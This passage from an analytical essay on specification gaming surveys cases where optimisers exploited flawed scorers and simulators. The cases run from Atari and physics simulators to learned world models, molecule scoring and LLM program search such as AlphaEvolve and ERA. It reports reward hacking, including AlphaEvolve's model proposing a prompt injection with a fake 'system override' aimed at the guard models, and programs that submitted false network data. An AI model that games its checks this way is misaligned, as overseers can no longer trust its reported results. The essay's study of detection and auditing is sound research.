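Each network had 1.7 million parameters. It received the last four processed frames of the game, in greyscale at 84 by 84 pixels, and chose the joystick action with the highest output. The strategy scored each of the 798 offspring in a generation on a single game, which lasted at most 25,000 decisions, or 100,000 frames.

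The researchers did three runs per game, each with 400 processors for ten hours, and then tested each run's final network over 30 playthroughs. The network's parameters stayed fixed, but the player did nothing for up to 30 steps at the start of each playthrough to vary the starting conditions. For comparison, the researchers also ran their own implementation of the OpenAI-style strategy.

| Q*bert run, ordered by mean score | Canonical strategy: mean | Standard deviation | OpenAI-style strategy: mean | Standard deviation |
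|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 263,242 | 433,050 | 12,775 | 0 |
| Middle | 16,673 | 6 | 5,075 | 0 |
| Lowest | 5,137 | 4,094 | 4,300 | 0 |

In the run that averaged 263,242, the network completed the first level and then hopped from platform to platform in no obvious order. The platforms blinked and the score rose rapidly until the game reached its time limit, without moving on to the second level. Lehman and colleagues, who include Chrabaszcz and Hutter, add that the network had to complete the first level in a specific sequence. Neither account lists the hops, and the researchers didn't know why the bug occurred.

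The standard deviation of the scores (433,050) is larger than the mean (263,242) because the bug appeared in only 8 of the 30 test games, and the other 22 had low scores. If all 8 games had one score and all 22 had another, those scores would be about 980,000 and 2,000. The higher figure agrees with the reported score of nearly a million points when the bug occurred. The previous record was around 24,000. The game's counter restarts after 99,999, so it would have rolled over about nine times.

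The average therefore poorly describes how this network usually played. The best network from the OpenAI-style strategy scored 12,775 in every test game, so it probably outscored the exploiting network in most of them. Comparing medians would have ranked the OpenAI-style network higher and hidden the exploit.

An unreliable exploit can still dominate selection. If the offspring triggered the bug as often as the final network did, about 213 of the 798 would do so in each generation and take all 50 selected places. An offspring that played well without the bug would not influence the next centre. The strategy uses only the order of the scores, so this would happen whether the bug was worth a million points or just slightly more than good play.

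Finding the bug also took time. Chrabaszcz and colleagues saved a network from each run within the first fifth of its training time, and none of the three networks from the canonical strategy averaged more than 8,000 points.

The same study found a second strategy in Q*bert. The player collected some points and then ignored the rest of the level. It waited until an enemy was next to it, then jumped off the pyramid, and the enemy followed. The player lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for another life, so it could repeat the cycle.

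Two choices in the set-up encouraged this behaviour. Chrabaszcz and colleagues let games continue after the player died, so that the search could find strategies that span several lives. If they had ended each training game at the first death, as some researchers do, the player could have earned no more points after the jump. They also used the game's full point values instead of capping each reward, as some reinforcement learning methods do, so a large bonus could outweigh many small rewards for normal play.

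The two publications give different explanations of how the trick works. According to the original study, the player takes advantage of the game's rules by losing a life and earning another. According to the later collection, a known bug keeps the game from counting the jump as a lost life. The behaviour on the screen is the same in both accounts, so the discrepancy doesn't cast doubt on whether it happened, but it shows that even first-hand accounts can be unreliable about mechanisms.

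### Reinforcement learning breaks simulators too

All these cases involve evolution, partly because Lehman and colleagues asked only researchers in that field. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts from across machine learning. Sixteen were new, and the other ten came from public sources such as papers, interviews and blog posts. One retells how a player of the video game Doom exploited a learned model of the game, but many of the others involve hand-written simulators.

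Researchers at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train two teams to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator with movable boxes, ramps and walls. In an early version, the playing area had no boundary. The hiders, who got a head start, picked up a wall and kept running away with it, holding it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers then enclosed the area and added a penalty for leaving it.

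The hiders then learned to build shelters, and the seekers learned to climb over the walls with ramps. Later, both teams exploited faults in the physics. The hiders pushed ramps into a corner at an angle that sent the ramps through the outer wall, which left the seekers with nothing to climb. The seekers learned to get on top of a box and ride it along the ground to the shelter, which a real person couldn't do. This worked because the simulator let agents apply a force to themselves whether or not they were touching the ground.

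Another case comes from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of battles in the strategy game StarCraft II in which a separate agent controls each unit. Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues that rewards rose during early experiments, so his team thought the agents were learning to fight. When the researchers watched the games, they saw the units running out of the area in which the agents could control them. StarCraft's built-in AI, a fairly competent player, then took over. The team changed the boundary so that this no longer happened.

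This exploit was probably much easier to learn than the task, because each unit only had to keep moving until it crossed the boundary. Winning as intended required several agents to coordinate their attacks, with precise commands for each unit.

In a third case, researchers removed a rule that ended each trial when a simulated humanoid's torso dropped too low. They wanted to find many different ways of moving, including some in which the feet rarely touched the ground, but they assumed that moving with no foot contact at all was impossible. The humanoid fell over and pushed itself along with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air.

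An evolutionary algorithm had found something similar with a simulated six-legged robot. When the researchers asked for gaits in which the feet never touched the ground, the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Dharna and colleagues cite the resemblance as evidence that both evolution and reinforcement learning find such solutions. The humanoid is weak evidence for this, because its training algorithm combined reinforcement learning with ideas from an evolutionary method called novelty search. Neither robot's gait depended on a fault in the simulated physics. The hide-and-seek and StarCraft cases are better evidence that reinforcement learning can exploit faults in a simulator without evolution.

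### Why the cases give no rates

A single well-documented case is enough to prove that a flaw exists and that a particular method can reach it. It can also establish the mechanism, especially if the behaviour disappears when researchers fix the suspected flaw. The StarCraft team could test their explanation this way by changing the boundary. The scores show that the Q*bert bug exists, but nobody has identified its cause.

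Neither collection lets us work out how often a method games its score, because neither counts the runs that found no exploit. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 "greatest hits" from the stories submitted to them. Dharna and colleagues asked for cases in which AI surprised its creators, especially in ways that might seem unsafe, so researchers whose systems behaved as expected had no reason to reply. The team also approached some researchers whom they expected to have a good story.

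Ordinary research papers have the opposite bias. Lehman and colleagues note that researchers usually report their final, successful experiments as if they had done no others, so an exploit that someone finds and fixes in the first week may never appear in print. Since the collections leave out uneventful runs and papers omit many exploits, we can't tell from either how common exploits are. Lehman and colleagues conclude that surprises are common in digital evolution. They may well be right, since many of them have decades of experience, but they also suggest surveying researchers to measure how often surprises happen.

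Counting reported exploits can rank two methods in the wrong order. Suppose researchers find exploits in 5% of 1,000 projects that use evolution and in 20% of 100 projects that use another method. If they report every case, there will be 50 reports for evolution and 20 for the other method, even though the other method leads to exploits four times as often.

Unlike most sources, the Q*bert study reports every run in its main comparison, but it has too few runs to give a useful estimate of how often a search finds the bug. One of the three runs with the canonical strategy has a score that suggests it found the bug, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 91% for the true rate. None of the three runs with the OpenAI-style strategy has such a score, which gives an interval of 0% to 71%. These intervals overlap so much that we can't tell which strategy is more likely to find the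 bug.

People are also more likely to report exploits that are easy to see, such as a robot that vibrates across the floor or a score of a million points. If a simulator had slightly too much friction and a robot's gait depended on it, the robot would look normal and there would be nothing striking to report. The researchers might find out only when they built the robot, or they might blame its poor performance on something else.

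A simulator with no known exploits can still be unsound. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to find the Oracle, a character in the dungeon game NetHack. The Oracle lives several levels down, and earlier methods had often failed to reach it. The new agent was credited with finding it in 40% of attempts without leaving the first level. It killed and ate a yellow mold, which made it hallucinate, so the monsters around it kept changing appearance. When one looked like the Oracle, the scorer recorded a success.

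Earlier algorithms had trained in the same environment without finding this exploit. The researchers suspected that their agent found it because it explored more effectively, with extra rewards based on a language model's judgement of what counts as progress in the game.

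## What changes when the simulator is a learned model?

Programmers can fix a flaw in a hand-written simulator by changing the specific part that causes it. Sims could fix his collision code, and the StarCraft team could move a boundary. A learned simulator is a set of numbers, often millions, that training has adjusted until the model's predictions match recorded data, so there is no faulty line to correct. It has small errors almost everywhere, and they can become large outside the recorded data because training only reduces errors on the recorded examples.

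A straight line fitted to a curve has the same problem. Between 0 and 0.5 radians, the line y = x matches the sine of x to within 0.021, so someone who had measured only that range would have little reason to doubt it. At x = 3, the line gives 3, but the sine of 3 is about 0.14. An optimiser using the line to find the highest sine would pick the largest x available, where the line's error is largest.

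### The highest prediction is often a mistake

Selecting the candidate with the highest predicted score favours overestimates, even when the model's errors are random. Suppose every candidate has a true score of 50, and a model predicts each score with a random error whose standard deviation is 10. The highest prediction averages about 65 among 10 candidates, 82 among 1,000 and 99 among a million, although the winner's true score is still 50.

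*World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) warns that a learned simulator may be useful for ranking policies but unsafe for optimising them if it can be exploited. A likely reason is that an optimiser may try millions of candidates, so it has far more chances than someone ranking five finished policies to find one that scores well only because of the simulator's errors.

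The effect is worse when the model's predictions are much more accurate for some candidates than for others. Suppose now that true scores vary, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. Of 1,000 candidates, 990 resemble the model's training data and 10 don't.

| | Familiar candidates | Unfamiliar candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Number of candidates | 990 | 10 |
| Standard deviation of the model's error | 1 | 30 |
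| Highest prediction, on average | 83 | 99 |
| True score of that candidate, on average | 82 | 55 |

Only one candidate in a hundred is unfamiliar, but an unfamiliar candidate has the highest prediction about 80% of the time. An iterated search would draw its next candidates from around the one with the highest prediction, so the share of unfamiliar candidates would grow.

### A Doom level without fireballs

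In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a player for a level of the video game Doom without running the game during the search. The player has to dodge fireballs shot by monsters on the far side of a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. A player solves the level if it averages more than 750 over 100 games.

The researchers first recorded 10,000 games in which the player acted at random, then used the recordings to train two neural networks. The first, with about 4.4 million parameters, compresses each frame into 64 numbers. The second, with about 1.7 million, predicts the next 64 numbers and whether the player dies, given the current numbers, the player's action and a memory of earlier frames. It works as a simulator of the level when it takes its own predictions as its next inputs.

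The player had only 1,088 adjustable weights, which it multiplied by the 64 numbers and the contents of the memory to choose an action. CMA-ES, the evolution strategy that adapts its own noise, tuned these weights to maximise survival time inside the model.

In early experiments, the search found a way of moving that, in some games, kept the monsters from shooting any fireballs. Even when a fireball began to form, the player could move in a way that made it vanish, which isn't possible in the real game.

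Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a policy usually leads the model into states unlike its training data, where its predictions are wrong. Random play probably contained few long, deliberate patterns of movement, so the model had little evidence of their effects. The player could also read the model's memory, whereas a human player sees only the screen. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's internal state. CMA-ES could therefore tune the player to respond directly to whatever in the model's memory preceded a fireball.

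### What temperature did

The second network gives probabilities for several possible futures, such as one in which a monster shoots and one in which it doesn't, and the simulator picks among them at random. A setting called temperature, written τ, controls how random this choice is. The usual formula gives an outcome with probability p a weight of p^(1/τ), then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

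For example, suppose the network gives a monster a 10% chance of shooting. At τ = 1 the chance stays at 10%. At τ = 0.5 it falls to about 1.2%, and at τ = 0.1 to about one in 3.5 billion. At τ = 1.3 it rises to about 16%.

Ha and Schmidhuber trained players at five temperatures and tested them in 100 games of the real level. The figures after the ± signs show how much scores varied.

| Temperature | Score inside the model | Score in the real game |
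|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random policy | not applicable | 210 ± 108 |

The two players with nearly perfect scores inside the model scored slightly below a random policy in the real game. The gap could be chance, since it was measured over only 100 games, so the safest interpretation is that they learned nothing useful in training. Choosing the player with the highest score inside the model would have meant choosing the worst of the five.

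At τ = 0.1, the monsters in the model failed to shoot no matter what the player did. This failure differs from the clever movement in the early experiments. Almost any player would survive to the time limit, so CMA-ES had almost nothing to select for, and the near-perfect score required no skill.

Higher temperatures help partly by bringing back the fireballs, which a player must dodge to survive. They also make exploits less reliable. If an exploit needs 50 predictions in a row to favor the player, and each has a 99% chance of doing so, the exploit works in about 61% of games. If extra randomness lowers that chance to 90%, it works in about 0.5%. Dodging is affected less, because a player can react to each fireball as it comes. At τ = 1.15, the model was harder than the real level, and the player scored higher in the real level than in the model.

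Too much randomness makes the model worse for training the player. Fireballs move erratically, and the player sometimes dies for no visible reason, so survival depends more on luck. At τ = 1.30, the score in the real game fell to 753, barely enough to solve the level, though it varied much less from game to game. Ha and Schmidhuber describe this player's strategy as less risky.

The score inside the model fell steadily as the temperature rose, so the researchers could find the best setting, 1.15, only by playing the real game. That took few resources for Doom but would take many for a robot.

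### Penalising uncertainty

Temperature adds randomness everywhere, including where the model is accurate. A more selective remedy is to lower each candidate's predicted score in proportion to the model's likely error. In the example with 1,000 candidates, subtracting one standard deviation of the error from every prediction cuts the unfamiliar candidates' share of wins from about 80% to about 23%, and subtracting two cuts it to about 2%. However, the search then also passes over good unfamiliar candidates.

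It is hard to know how large a learned model's error is in a region without data. A common method is to train several models and measure how much they disagree, but the models can agree closely and all be wrong. For example, ten straight lines fitted to accurate measurements of the sine curve below 0.5 radians would all give roughly 3 at x = 3, where the true value is about 0.14. Ha and Schmidhuber similarly note that models which estimate their own uncertainty reduce the problem without fully solving it.

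### Molecules and a second model

Drug researchers use learned models to predict whether a molecule will act on a particular protein, and then search for molecules with high predicted activity. *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers* (Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues, 2019) tested whether these searches exploit errors specific to one model. *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules* (Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto, 2022) reproduced the experiment and disputed its interpretation.

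The experiment splits a set of tested molecules in half and trains three models, each a collection of 100 decision trees. A model's score for a molecule is the share of its trees that classify the molecule as active. The first model is trained on one half, and its score guides the search. The second is trained on the same half with a different random seed, and the third is trained on the other half. The search doesn't use the second and third models, but the researchers track their scores as a check.

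Three search methods optimised the first model's score: a genetic algorithm, a neural network repeatedly retrained on its own best molecules, and a swarm method that moves many points through a numerical encoding of molecules. That score rose during the search, while the other two models' scores levelled off much lower and sometimes fell. Renz and colleagues concluded that the searches were exploiting quirks of the first model or its training data, and suggested stopping a search when the other two scores stop rising.

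Langevin and colleagues tested whether the gap would appear without a search. They set aside 10% of the molecules before training and added close chemical variants of them to get smoother statistics. Among these, the molecules that the first model scored highest already scored much lower on the third. For the protein EGFR, the top molecules scored between 0.5 and 0.6 on the first model and below 0.2 on the third. The gap during the searches was no larger than these differences would predict, so they attributed it to the models rather than the search methods.

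Their result is a real example of selection favouring errors that raise the score. Picking the highest-scoring molecules from a list was enough to select ones that the first model probably overrated. The models also had little training data, since the three datasets held between 667 and 842 molecules each, of which only 40 to 140 were active.

Langevin and colleagues then built two tasks on which the models agreed about the set-aside molecules. For one, they paired similar molecules and put one from each pair in each half of the data. For the other, they used 200 trees and required at least three training molecules at each endpoint of a tree, which makes it harder for a tree to memorise a single molecule. The gap between the scores largely disappeared. However, they also started the searches from the set-aside molecules instead of a random sample from a large database, so better models may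 not fully explain the change.

Agreement between the models didn't guarantee good chemistry. The neural network still generated molecules with repeated nitrogen-rich rings and long chains containing sulphur–sulphur bonds, which chemists wouldn't consider plausible drugs. All three models were trained on the same kind of data, and comparing models can't reveal errors they share.

Search can also exploit a score that is computed rather than fitted. *Directly Optimizing for Synthesizability in Generative Molecular Design using Retrosynthesis Models* (2024) includes a run that optimised only a docking score, which estimates how well a molecule fits into a protein. The molecules that scored best were greasy and carbon-rich. Such molecules tend to stick to many proteins and dissolve poorly, so a good docking score is little evidence of their value as drugs.

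### Robots trained in generated video

Researchers now train robot policies inside learned models much larger than the one for Doom. These policies are vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They first learn to imitate human demonstrations. Reinforcement learning can improve them further, but it needs more trials than a physical robot can easily perform.

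A video model can simulate the robot and its surroundings. It takes recent camera images and the policy's planned movements and generates the images that should follow. The policy uses those images to plan its next movements, and the cycle repeats. Another network classifies whether the generated images show that the task has succeeded, so the score depends on two learned models.

*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses "hallucination" to mean a systematic mismatch between imagined and real outcomes in this loop. For example, the video may show a gripper picking up an object that the real gripper would miss. The policy then receives a reward for movements that would fail on the real robot.

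The mismatch can grow in two ways. The video model builds on its own output, so early errors carry forward. On recordings that Jiang and colleagues kept out of training, a standard measure of visual error rose from 0.047 over 128 frames to 0.091 over 512. As the policy trains, it also starts to make movements that are rare in the video model's training data.

Jiang and colleagues train the policy with GRPO, a policy-gradient method that runs the policy several times from the same starting point and compares each run's score with the group's average. The Doom player was trained with an evolution strategy, but policies trained by either method can gain from a simulator's mistakes, which changing the optimiser would not fix.

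### Shorter predictions and fresh data

WoVR tries to limit hallucination in three ways. The video model always receives the first real frame of the run along with the most recent frames, which keeps the scene from drifting. Some imagined runs start from images recorded shortly before the point where the policy tends to fail, so the model has less to predict before reaching that point. Finally, the researchers run the partly trained policy in the real environment and update the video model with the new recordings before training continues.

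Jiang and colleagues tested this using LIBERO, a set of robot tasks in a conventional simulator, as the real environment. Before the update, success in the generated video could keep rising while success in LIBERO lagged behind. After the update, the two agreed more closely.

They also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. The policies had learned from one demonstration per task, and the results are averages over two groups of tasks.

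| Recordings used to train the video model | Starts near likely failures? | Success in LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | not applicable | 50.0% |
| 1,500 from the original policy | yes | 75.8% |
| 2,500 from the original policy | yes | 77.5% |
| 1,500 from the original policy, 1,000 from the improved one | no | 79.7% |
| 1,500 from the original policy, 1,000 from the improved one | yes | 82.5% |

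Another 1,000 recordings of the original policy added 1.7 percentage points, while 1,000 recordings of the improved policy added 6.7, as we would expect if the model's errors matter most where the policy has moved away from the data. But most of the improvement, 25.8 of 32.5 points, came without any update, so a policy can still improve a lot by training in a model that hallucinates.

WoVR's gains carried over to physical robots. On a Franka Panda arm, average success over three tasks rose from 51.1% to 80.0%. An earlier method called WMPO, which also trains in generated video but doesn't explicitly control hallucination, reached 64.5%. On the less precise AgileX Piper arm, success rose from 15.5% to 28.9%, against 18.9% for WMPO. Each average covers 90 trials, so chance is unlikely to explain WoVR's improvement over the original policy on either arm, but it could plausibly explain WoVR's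 lead over WMPO on the Piper.

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) extended the method in *WoVR+* to robots with several cameras and to longer tasks. They found that randomness in the policy's movements can make hallucination worse. Reinforcement learning needs some variation to discover better actions, but independent noise at every moment makes the arm jitter, and the video model predicts jittery motion badly. WoVR+ therefore applies coherent noise to a whole block of movements at once. In Doom, by contrast, the helpful randomness was in the simulator's predictions, not the player's actions.

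For long tasks, WoVR+ trains each stage separately, starting from recorded images of the beginning of that stage. Success at a four-stage phone-packing task rose from 30% to 75%. Across six tasks on real robots, average success was 16.7 percentage points higher than for policies trained only by imitation.

### Reducing the reward for hallucinated success

In *HaWMPO*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) keep the video model fixed and train a detector to recognise its mistakes. To make training examples, they feed recorded movements into the video model and compare the generated clips with camera footage of the same movements. They combine measures of agreement in content, depth and motion with a measure of image quality to produce a hallucination score from 0 to 1. The detector learns to predict this score from the generated clip, the movements and two reference images, so it can work during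 imagined runs, when no real recording exists.

People labelled 50 test clips and judged 18 of them to be hallucinated. Given one hallucinated and one faithful clip, the detector scores the hallucinated clip higher about 94% of the time. Choosing the clip with worse image quality finds the hallucinated one only 31% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The hallucinated clips in this small sample tended to look better than the faithful ones.

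HaWMPO uses the detector to reduce rewards:

R_new = (1 − αH) · R

R is the original reward, H is the hallucination score, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 0.3, a success with the maximum hallucination score keeps 70% of its reward, so it still scores higher than a failure without hallucination that scores zero.

GRPO can cancel the penalty. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If one run out of eight has a hallucinated success and the other seven score zero, the successful run ends up about 2.5 standard deviations above average whether its reward is the full 1 or a penalised 0.7. The penalty matters only if the group also contains a different nonzero reward. If a real success scores 1, the hallucinated one scores 0.7 and the other six runs score zero, the two successes end up about 2.0 and 1.2 standard deviations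 above average. Training then reinforces the real success more strongly, but it still reinforces the hallucinated one.

On three groups of LIBERO tasks, HaWMPO raised average success from 48.7% to 63.7%, while a version of WoVR without the update from fresh recordings reached 60.9%. HaWMPO led WoVR by 8.0 points on one group and 2.6 on another, but trailed by 2.4 on the third, called Goal. With α = 1, HaWMPO reached 66.2% on Goal, ahead of WoVR's 64.0%. The paper is inconsistent about whether the researchers chose α separately for each group, but its main result for Goal matches the one for a fixed α of 0.3.

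The best penalty, like the best temperature in Doom, depended on the task. The detector is also a learned model, so training against it can push a policy towards clips in which both the video model and the detector are wrong. The test on 50 labelled clips doesn't measure how well the detector stays accurate when a policy is trained against it.

Chen and colleagues also tried two tasks on a physical G1 robot, putting a tissue in a box and headphones on a stand. The original policy succeeded in 27 of 40 trials, WoVR in 29 and HaWMPO in 32. HaWMPO's five extra successes over the original policy could easily be luck, and Chen and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

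## What changes when a language model proposes the candidates?

Feldt's search changed its braking programs at random. In program search with a language model, the model reads an existing program, usually with its score, and writes an edited version, called a proposal. A fixed evaluator runs and scores the proposal, and an archive or tree keeps the programs that score well. The next prompt includes some of those programs, and the cycle repeats.

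*Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of AlphaEvolve, a program search system from Google DeepMind, on 67 mathematical problems. It illustrates the method with the problem of finding a network of 50 points that has as many links as possible but no loops of three or four links. An ordinary local search adds or removes one link at a time. A program search edits the code that generates the network, so one edit can rearrange every link. Calling a language model takes far more compute than adding a link, so the search often tries thousands or even millions of times fewer candidates. It can still succeed because many good networks can be generated by short programs.

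### Why informed edits need fewer tries

One edit to a program can make many coordinated changes. In the earlier example, random sampling needed about 3.1 million tries for a 95% chance of setting all 20 switches correctly. One line of code can set all 20, and if the model writes a line that sets them correctly in one proposal out of 50, about 150 proposals give the same chance.

The model may also be able to read the scorer's code. One AlphaEvolve problem was to stack blocks so that they overhang a table as far as possible. The model could see the scoring code, which tested whether the stack was stable to within a small numerical tolerance. Its program used the textbook positions, shifted back by twice that tolerance so that the stack would pass. This was a legitimate solution, but a model that can find a tolerance by reading the code might find a missing check the same way.

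Knowledge from training also helps the model propose good candidates. Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve a problem in Fourier analysis whose known answer is a bell curve, and it proposed the bell curve immediately or within a couple of rounds. A conventional optimiser would have adjusted a list of numbers until they approximated the curve.

AlphaEvolve used the same kind of knowledge to find an exploit in a logic puzzle. Three guards stood in front of three doors that hid prizes of $0, $100 and $110. One guard always told the truth, one always lied, and the third told the truth only about the prize behind door A. AlphaEvolve had to write a program that asked two yes/no questions and then chose a door. Cheap language models played the guards, and the score was the average prize over all 36 arrangements of guards and doors.

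Within minutes, AlphaEvolve found questions that would always win $110 if the guards followed their rules. The questions won only $83 on average because their logic confused the cheap models playing the guards. Simpler wording raised the average to $94. AlphaEvolve's model then proposed prompt injection, or slipping new instructions to another language model, and wrote, "we attack the framework of the simulation itself." The final program told the guard that a system override required it to answer truthfully, and it won $110 every time. Random changes to a question's text would be very unlikely to produce that sentence.

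A proposal can also contain its own search. In AlphaEvolve's usual mode, each proposal is a program that searches for the best mathematical object it can find within a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and it may try millions of objects. If one object in a million triggers a flaw in the scorer, a single proposal may be enough to find it. The overall search then needs fewer proposals, but it may test the scorer on far more objects.

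These examples don't prove that a language model exploits flaws more often than random mutation does. No one has measured an advantage for either method on the same flawed scorer, and a model's knowledge may steer it towards ordinary programs that do the intended task.

### Solar panels in mid-air

A flat solar panel collects less light in the morning and evening, when the sun is low. At 7 a.m. on the summer solstice in Boston, the sun is about 20 degrees above the horizon, and a flat panel receives only about a third of the light it would get facing the sun. In *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*, Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026) looked for three-dimensional structures that would collect more energy over that day.

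They used Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), a tree search in which a language model edits programs. Each program generated a structure as a list of triangular panels, with nine coordinates per triangle. The simulator, adapted from one that other researchers had published in 2012, divided every panel into small cells. Every six minutes of the simulated day, it traced a line from the centre of each cell towards the sun. If the line hit another panel, the cell was in shade. Otherwise, the simulator calculated how much light the cell absorbed at that angle and followed the reflected light for one bounce. The score was the total energy for the day.

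The first search found designs that yielded about four times as much energy as a flat plate. In the best one, candidate 104, panels hung about 10 metres above the ground with nothing to hold them up, and light passed underneath. The simulator modelled light but not gravity, so it didn't penalize unsupported panels.

The missing supports probably don't explain the whole gain. By a rough calculation from the sun's path, even a box as tall as it is wide intercepts only about 2.2 times as much direct sunlight over that day as its base does. A flat plate reflects some of its light, so a structure that absorbed all the light entering the box would yield about 2.6 times as much as the plate. A fourfold yield suggests that the simulator counted some light more than once or that some panels lay outside the permitted box. Brenner and colleagues encountered both problems during their searches but don't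 link either to candidate 104.

Antigravity, a coding agent from Google, identified the floating panels and proposed a check based on breadth-first search. The check starts with the triangles that touch the ground and keeps adding triangles that share a corner with one it has already reached, until it can add no more. If any triangles are left over, part of the design is floating, and the design receives a heavy penalty.

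This check catches panels with no connection to the ground, but it doesn't test whether the structure would stand. A large roof that touched a wall at a single corner would pass.

### Slivers that cast no shadow

With the connectivity check in place, ERA again found designs with very high scores, made of slivers less than a millimetre across and panels stacked almost on top of one another. The ray tracer failed to register such small gaps and surfaces, so light passed through solid panels and several panels could collect the same light. If ten stacked panels each receive full sunlight in the simulator, they produce ten times as much energy as one, whereas on a real roof the top panel would shade the other nine.

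The connectivity check couldn't prevent this, because a stack of panels can be connected to the ground. Brenner and colleagues added a penalty for overlapping panels, though they don't give its formula. They also gave a score of zero to any design with a corner outside the box.

In their general procedure, ERA proposed structures and the simulator scored them. Antigravity and a human expert then checked the results for designs that broke the laws of physics. Antigravity wrote a patch that corrected the simulator or added a constraint, and ERA started a new search. The researchers repeated these steps until they saw no more violations, then ran searches with different limits on total panel area.

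| Design | Limit on panel area, relative to the flat plate | Energy, relative to the flat plate |
|---|---|---|
| Flat plate | 1 | 1.00 |
| Tilted sawtooth (candidate 85) | 3 | 1.82 |
| High table (candidate 188) | 3 | 1.99 |
| Open cube, designed by people in 2012 | 5 | 2.24 |
| South-facing cavity (candidate 60) | 5 | 2.30 |
| Tilted waffle (candidate 108) | 20 | 2.29 |

All these yields are below the rough ceiling of 2.6, so they are at least physically possible. The high table is the most useful result because it collects 89% as much energy as the open cube with 40% less panel area.

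The cavity's lead over the open cube is less certain. It is only 2.9%, and it comes from the same simulator that the search had exploited, so a small optical error could account for all of it. Scoring both designs with an independently written ray tracer would be a better test than inspecting their shapes again.

### Counting exploits in 600 runs

*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) counts the runs with no exploit as well as those with one, which the collections of anecdotes do not. It analyses 600 logged runs from three search methods, each run 40 times on each of five tasks. Each run had 200 rounds, for a total of 120,000 proposals. OpenEvolve keeps an archive of programs divided into separate groups, EvoX changes its own selection rule as it runs, and AdaEvolve adapts its search in other ways. All three used the language model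 gpt-5-mini.

Two of the tasks were mathematical: packing circles into a square, and placing points in a triangle so that no three form a very small triangle (the Heilbronn problem). The other three came from computer systems: scheduling database transactions, planning how to broadcast data between cloud regions (Cloudcast), and allocating requests to language models (PRISM).

| Task | What the scorer accepted | Runs whose best program failed the check |
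|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | A schedule with 3 of the 300 transactions | 3 of 120 |
| Cloudcast | A plan that sent no data | 2 of 113 |
| Cloudcast | A working plan with a false price | 2 of 113 |
| PRISM | A server that answered 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
| Circle packing | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |
| Heilbronn | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |

Three of the five scorers accepted programs that skipped most of the task. The share of runs that ended in such a program varied from 0% to 18%, even though the model and search methods stayed the same. The mathematical scorers checked the whole answer, for example by rejecting any Heilbronn solution with a point outside the triangle.

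The largest false result was in transaction scheduling, where the score was throughput. The winning program scored about 21,300, roughly five times the score of the best program from independent sampling, but it scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions. The best complete schedules scored about 4,400. A nearly empty schedule finishes early, so it can get a high score if the scorer doesn't count the transactions.

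Only 3 of the 120 scheduling runs ended with this exploit, but researchers usually report the best of many runs. If 2.5% of runs end in an exploit that outscores everything else, the best of 40 runs has about a 64% chance of being an exploit.

Selection also spread the exploit within a run. In the worst case, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used it, as did more than a third of all candidates. The archive probably helps spread the exploit as well as preserve it, because the next prompt shows the model high-scoring programs to improve, and any that use the exploit serve as examples of good work.

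### Re-running a few programs instead of all of them

The logs for transaction scheduling and Cloudcast didn't record whether a program had done the whole task, so Oved and colleagues reran programs and counted the transactions placed or the pieces of data delivered. PRISM's logs recorded the share of requests that succeeded, so the researchers could exclude its invalid programs without rerunning them.

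The audit goes through the programs in a search run in order and records the best score that has passed the check so far. It re-runs a program only if that program's score is higher than the recorded one. This took about six re-runs per search run, instead of 200.

Six is about what we would expect if the scores came in random order. The first program is always a new best, the second has a one in two chance of being one, the third has a one in three chance, and so on. The expected number of new bests in 200 programs is

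1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/200 ≈ 5.9

Real searches tend to improve, which produces more new bests, but they also go long stretches without progress. The audit takes more compute when exploits are common. An exploit never raises the best valid score, so the audit has to re-run each new program that uses it. The worst scheduling run would need at least 69 re-runs.

Re-running also can't catch a program that produces the same false result every time. Cloudcast's simulator calculated the price of a plan from network data that the program submitted, not from the network in the task. Two winning programs delivered all the data but submitted altered network data, so the simulator calculated a fraction of the true price. The researchers got the same false price when they ran these programs again, and found the problem only by comparing the submitted network with the real one. One of the two had been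 the best EvoX program for Cloudcast, and removing it cut EvoX's lead over independent sampling from 8% to 5%.

The fix for Cloudcast is to calculate the price from the original network, which the program can't alter. For the other systems tasks, Oved and colleagues suggest that the search also record how much of the task each candidate completes, one extra number per program that would have made the re-runs unnecessary.

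### Did independent sampling find the exploits too?

For comparison, the researchers had the same model write 8,000 programs for each task from the task description alone. On transaction scheduling, the best of these programs scored about a fifth as much as the winning exploit, so none of them appears to have used it.

This is weak evidence that sampling is safer, because the evolutionary methods used far more computation. Their 24,000 scheduling proposals used about 820 million tokens (the units of text that a language model reads and writes), while the samples used about 38 million. Three evolutionary runs found the exploit, and at the same rate per token we would expect only about 0.14 exploiting runs among the samples. Finding none is therefore consistent with both methods discovering the exploit equally often per token.

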